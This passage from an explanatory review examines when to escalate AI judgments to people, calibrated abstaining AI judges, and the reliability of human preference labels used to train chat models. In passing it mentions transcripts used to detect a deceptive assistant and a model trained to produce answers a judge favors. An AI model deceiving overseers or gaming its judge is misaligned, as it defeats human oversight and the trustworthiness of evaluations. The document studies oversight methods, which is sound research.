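Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions, although the result looks like people overtaking the AI. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Even though the AI was wrong on most of the questions, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the improvement came from those it had right. A routing system gains nothing by sending those questions to people, because it could have kept the AI's answers.

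Majority voting shrinks the improvement further. When three people voted without suggestions, they were right 35.2% of the time, 6.8 points more than one person alone. Three people with suggestions were right 38.5% of the time, only 0.2 points more than one person with suggestions. This is probably because people who read the same suggestions make the same mistakes, so their votes no longer correct one another. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

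In another form of help, the AI split each question into smaller tasks and passed only the doubtful ones to people. This helped with some web-search questions but scored zero on the deception transcripts. The AI had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no task to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### When to automate a case and when to show the machine's estimate

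*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), by economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, measures how accurate people are at each level of machine confidence. In the 2024 experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, working without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers recalibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants saw the recalibrated probability, could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and learned the truth after each statement.

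If the AI's probability is x and the system decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If the system shows x to a person and lets her decide, she is right with probability V(x), which the researchers estimated from the participants' answers.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person sees the probability and decides |
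|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69% and less accurate outside that range. The best policy is therefore to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the rest, together with the AI's probability. The researchers predicted that this policy would be 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, 73.5% for people who always saw its probability, and 67.3% for people who never saw it.

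Showing people the probability matters much less once the confident cases are automated. If people judged the uncertain cases without seeing it, and the cutoffs were adjusted slightly, predicted accuracy would still be 74.8%. This makes sense because an estimate near 50% gives a person little useful information.

The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. Each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction, and the policies ranked as expected. This is stronger evidence than a score on the data used to choose the policy. But the labels are imperfect. When the researchers reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the official label on three and couldn't decide on another three.

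Participants did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, even though they could have copied its answer. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true.

People could well distrust the AI system too much in the MIT study and trust it too much in the DeepMind study, because the two mistakes arose under different conditions. The DeepMind participants saw a verdict backed by reasoning and sources, and their trust did harm on sentences where the AI system was unsure. The MIT participants saw only a number, and their distrust did harm on statements where the AI system was confident.

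Better models leave people with less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate involved no new participants, so it assumes people would react to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

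### AI judges that abstain under a guarantee

These studies set a threshold and then measured how accurate the result was. It is also possible to choose an acceptable error rate first and work out a threshold that meets it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for AI judges that predict which of two texts people would prefer. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and the method aims to ensure that

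P(the judge agrees with the human label, given that it issues a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

The calibration data can be unrepresentative by chance, so the user also sets a small limit, δ, on the probability that the method fails. With α = 10% and δ = 10%, the method has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold at which the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides.

To find the threshold, the researchers take a few hundred pairs of texts that people have already labelled. They start with a very strict cutoff and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that clear it. From this count they calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, set above the observed rate to allow for chance. As long as this limit stays within α, they lower the cutoff and repeat. Suppose α is 10% and 100 pairs clear the cutoff. With 5 disagreements the upper limit is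 about 9.1%, so the cutoff passes. With 6 it is just over 10%, so the cutoff fails, although the observed rate is 6%.

Escalation makes this cheaper. A small model judges each pair first, and a larger model judges it only if the small one is unsure. If the last model is unsure too, the system abstains. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 90% target, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits, because GPT-4 was overconfident.

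A poor measure of the judge's confidence wouldn't break the guarantee, but the system would have to abstain more often to meet it. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues showed each model examples of several annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot replies, this improved GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

The guarantee covers how often the judge agrees with human labels, not how often it is right. Suppose the labels are right on 80 of 100 cases and the judge agrees with 90 of the labels. The judge is right on 90 cases if all ten disagreements are on wrongly labelled cases, but on only 70 if they are all on correctly labelled ones. When the labels come from people who were fooled by convincing errors, a judge can meet its target by accepting the same errors.

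The guaranteed agreement rate is also an average over the cases the judge decides, so agreement could be 98% on one kind of case and 60% on another. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested the system on replies from chatbots that were absent from the calibration data, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. They didn't test replies from a model trained to produce answers the judge favors, which would be a harder case.

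### A second look with new evidence

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) applied a similar method to factual questions. An AI judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If it is unsure, the system searches the web and the same judge reassesses the answer using the top three results. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for human review, though the experiments didn't include any reviewers.

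In one test with a permitted error rate of 20%, an eight-billion-parameter judge gave verdicts on 7% of answers from memory alone and on 82% when it could search. With a permitted error rate of 5%, it gave almost no verdicts even when it could search. The search results made judges less sure in 14% to 29% of cases.

The guarantee covers errors measured against the labels in the calibration data. People could supply these labels, but in the main experiments another AI model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. "Correct" therefore means that this model judged the answer equivalent to the reference. That is closer to truth than a preference is, but mistakes in the reference or the comparison can still make a label wrong.

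The proof also requires a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers searched many pairs for the one that gave the most verdicts. This search favours pairs that look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter version that corrects for this. In their main results, the average error rate over 100 splits stayed within the permitted level, but the average doesn't show how many splits exceeded it.

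### When the next judge knows no more

When escalation worked, the next judge usually had information or ability that the first one lacked. The MIT participants could search the web, unlike GPT-4o. Badshah and colleagues gave their judge search results for its second look, and Jung and colleagues passed cases to a stronger model. None of the trials isolates the effect of passing a case to a judge with the same skill and information, but it can be roughly estimated from simple arithmetic and the voting results.

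Suppose Dana would be right on 60% of her 40 unclear cases, and she passes them to Eli, who finds the same cases unclear and is also right on 60% of them. The expected number of right verdicts stays at 24. With a 3-point penalty for mistakes, Eli should decline them too. If he gives verdicts anyway, the organization is no better off than if Dana had guessed, but its records now list the cases as settled by a second reviewer.

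Combining their verdicts can help if their mistakes are independent. In that case, Dana and Eli would agree on 52% of the unclear cases and be right on 69% of those, which is below the 75% needed to justify a verdict. Three such judges would all agree on 28% of the cases and be right on 77% of those. They could settle about 11 of the 40 cases, but after the penalty for mistakes, the extra work would gain only about one point.

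Real people's mistakes overlap, which reduces even this benefit. In the first DeepMind round, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five people with the same individual accuracy and independent mistakes would have reached about 90%. In the follow-up, voting barely helped once everyone had read the same two suggestions. An organization that wants a second opinion from an equally informed colleague should therefore collect it before she sees the first judge's verdict or the AI's suggestions.

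Before relying on escalation, a team should test the second judge on the kind of case that judge will receive, because overall accuracy is a poor guide. The DeepMind raters were 7 points less accurate than the AI system across all sentences but 11 points more accurate on the ones it passed to them. In the follow-up, people were less accurate than the AI even on the questions that were hardest for it.

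## Records of human labelling: unsure marks, ties and disagreement

Companies that train chat models pay people to compare pairs of answers, and websites such as Chatbot Arena collect similar votes from the public. This work produces far more human judgments than any experiment, and many labelling schemes let people express doubt. But the labels rarely come with a known right answer, so they show when people hesitate or disagree, but seldom when they are wrong.

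### Ways to mark a doubtful comparison

Some schemes make labellers choose an answer and then rate how strongly they prefer it. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, picked the better of two answers and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". A labeller could pick the last option either because they were certain the two answers were equally good or because they had no idea which was better. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes the next generation of models, the weakest rating was "marginally better", so labellers could no longer say they were unsure.

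Arenas usually let voters choose "tie" or "both are bad". A voter who chooses "both are bad" may have no doubt that both answers are poor. An audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "Both bad / cannot judge" as a single option, which mixes confident rejections with abstentions. Visitors can also leave without voting, and then there is no vote to analyse.

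A cleaner method is to ask about confidence separately. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three labellers compared each pair of answers and also said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. The labellers agreed more when they were all certain, but even then they were far from unanimous.

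### What the Llama 2 labels show

Meta trained two reward models to predict the labellers' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested them on comparisons held back from training. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model scored the labeller's chosen answer higher.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
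| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Agreement fell by 26 points for helpfulness and 39 points for safety from the strongest ratings to the weakest, where it was only about 5 points above chance. The strength of people's ratings therefore identified the labels that a model would find hard to predict.

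We can't tell from these figures whether the labellers or the reward models were at fault. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and on unsure pairs labellers pick it 60% of the time and the model picks it 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of those pairs. Swapping the two accuracies gives the same result. However, *Llama 2* reports that people also agreed with one another more on pairs with larger differences.

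Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share of weak or unsure ratings rose sharply over time. Meta attributes this to its models improving, so that labellers increasingly had to choose between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but the work also became harder. Meta asked labellers to write more complex prompts as the project went on, and the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens. Some of the increase could therefore have come from labellers being less able to tell which answer was better.

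### Disagreement with others and with oneself

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets where several people labelled each pair of answers. Not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences, labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In samples the researchers read by hand, the most common cause was the length of the answers, which contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from taste, which makes it a poor guide to doubt about whether an answer is correct.

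People sometimes disagree with themselves, which taste can't easily explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Published agreement figures can hide such problems. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues found only 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, which included the pairs with large disagreements.

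HelpSteer3 attributes the high figure partly to strict recruitment and quality control and partly to filtering. The researchers collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. If five people chose between two labels by coin toss, at least three would always match, so this method could produce perfect agreement from guesses.

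How much labellers hedge may also depend on which vendor hires them. One vendor supplied the labels for general, science and coding questions, where clear preferences were most common. Another supplied the multilingual labels, which clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

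### What arena ties mean

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute the usual assumption in arena ratings that a draw is evidence that two models are equally good. In three arena datasets, 30% to 40% of votes were draws. In one of them, draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on the likelihood of a draw. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system.

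*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties are more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the winner's margin. The two results may be compatible, because the second averages at least 200 decisive votes for each pair of models, which removes much of the variation between questions and makes a modest effect of closeness easier to see. A tie in a single vote may depend more on the question than on the models.

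How often people vote "both are bad" also depends on their standards. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", and the "both are bad" share had been rising. The researchers explain part of the rise by changes in the prompts, models and interface, and attribute the rest to the voters. This is a weak way to identify pickier voters, because the rest also includes the effect of any cause the researchers didn't measure.

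Some votes reflect little thought. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena, held online and at a conference, that counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This and other checks removed almost a quarter of the 1,685 votes. The removed votes would have looked like ordinary verdicts in a table of results. The remaining 1,291 included 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad".

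### What training does with doubtful labels

The simplest way to handle doubtful pairs is to drop them. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". The HelpSteer3 researchers removed every pair that any labeller had marked "Neither response is valid", and trained their reward models without the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. In theory a missing label can do less harm than a wrong one, but neither team reports how keeping the doubtful pairs would have changed its results.

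Llama 2's developers kept the unsure pairs and gave them less influence. Their training loss for each pair was

−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m),

where σ is the logistic function, r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and m is a margin that depends on the rating. In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "unsure". When the model scores both answers equally, an unsure pair then changes the scores about two-thirds as strongly as a "significantly better" pair.

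This raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Larger margins gave 62.9%, with a gain on the clearest pairs and a slight loss on the unsure ones. These accuracies were measured on held-out labels, so they don't show whether the resulting chat model gave better answers.

A third option is to keep the disagreement as a soft label. If three of four labellers prefer an answer, the model is trained to predict a 75% chance that it is preferred, instead of 100%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3.

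Zhang and colleagues show that majority labels can hide disagreement. Their reward model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted almost as large a gap between two answers when labellers were deeply divided as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.57 points when labellers agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Training a different kind of reward model on each MultiPref label separately made it generally less confident. The average probability it gave its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where people agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs where they agreed on a tie. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones, raising the AUROC by 0.16.

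Larger gains have appeared in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combined margins based on preference strength with an estimate of how noisy each prompt's labels were. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of ordinary DPO 68% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on another. But the version with these results also corrected for answer length, and the noise estimate came from how badly other models fitted the labels, not from labellers' reports of doubt.

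*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labellers who contradict themselves. This would reduce the influence of careless people, but someone who makes the same mistake every time would keep full weight. None of these results isolates the effect of removing pairs that people marked "unsure". A developer could measure that effect cheaply by training one model with those pairs and another with the same number of additional pairs that people labelled confidently.

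### Where an AI judge abstains, people agree less

Jung and colleagues built AI judges that abstain when their confidence is too low to meet a target for agreement with people. To check whether people also found those cases doubtful, the researchers collected three to five human labels for each Chatbot Arena comparison they examined. They measured agreement among the labellers as the share of labels that matched the majority.

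Average agreement, the share of labels that matched the majority, was 0.815 where the AI judges had abstained and 0.902 where they had given a verdict. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. There was no clear difference between the two groups in how much the compared answers varied in length or wording.

The agreement of 0.815 on the abstained items is only somewhat above chance. If three people choose between two answers by tossing coins, the average share in the majority is already 0.75, and with four or five people it is about 0.69. One person's label for an abstained item is therefore less dependable than usual. The two groups also overlapped considerably, with standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.16, so an AI judge's abstention is only a rough guide to whether people will disagree about a given case.

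### What an expert check could separate

An "unsure" mark can mean that the labeller lacks the knowledge to judge, that the answers are equally good, or that she didn't take the time to compare them. Ordinary labels can be ambiguous too. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless labeller as tossing a coin. If people choose answer A 90% of the time when careful, but are careful only half the time, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the labels. Careful people who are divided 70 to 30 produce the same record.

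Agreement between labellers doesn't establish that they are correct. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them, or about 265. In each of these disagreements where one answer was better, either both crowdworkers or both experts were wrong.

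Filtering by agreement leaves such errors in place. Suppose three people label 100 comparisons. They are all right on 60, each guess at random on 30, and all make the same mistake on 10 because it is convincing. The majority label is wrong on about 25. Keeping only unanimous labels reduces the errors to about 14, but all 10 shared errors remain, so they rise from 40% to 73% of the total.

A set of comparisons with expert-checked answers would separate some of these cases.

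| Labels | Experts find one answer better | Experts find the answers equal |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | Ignorance or haste | Probably a true tie |
| Disagreement | Some labellers missed a difference | Taste or guessing |
| Unanimous choice | Correct, or wrong together | Shared taste or bias |

The experts' answers don't show whether they lacked knowledge or rushed. To find out, an employer would need to record reading times or ask the same people again with more time. Labellers who rushed should then improve, while those who lack the knowledge should still be unsure or guess.

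Expertise alone isn't enough to create such a set, because the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. The questions need answers that experts can establish with firmer evidence than preference, such as a proof or a working program. The set must also include comparisons on which labellers were confident and unanimous, because, as with Dana's confident verdicts, no unsure mark or disagreement shows where the mistakes are.
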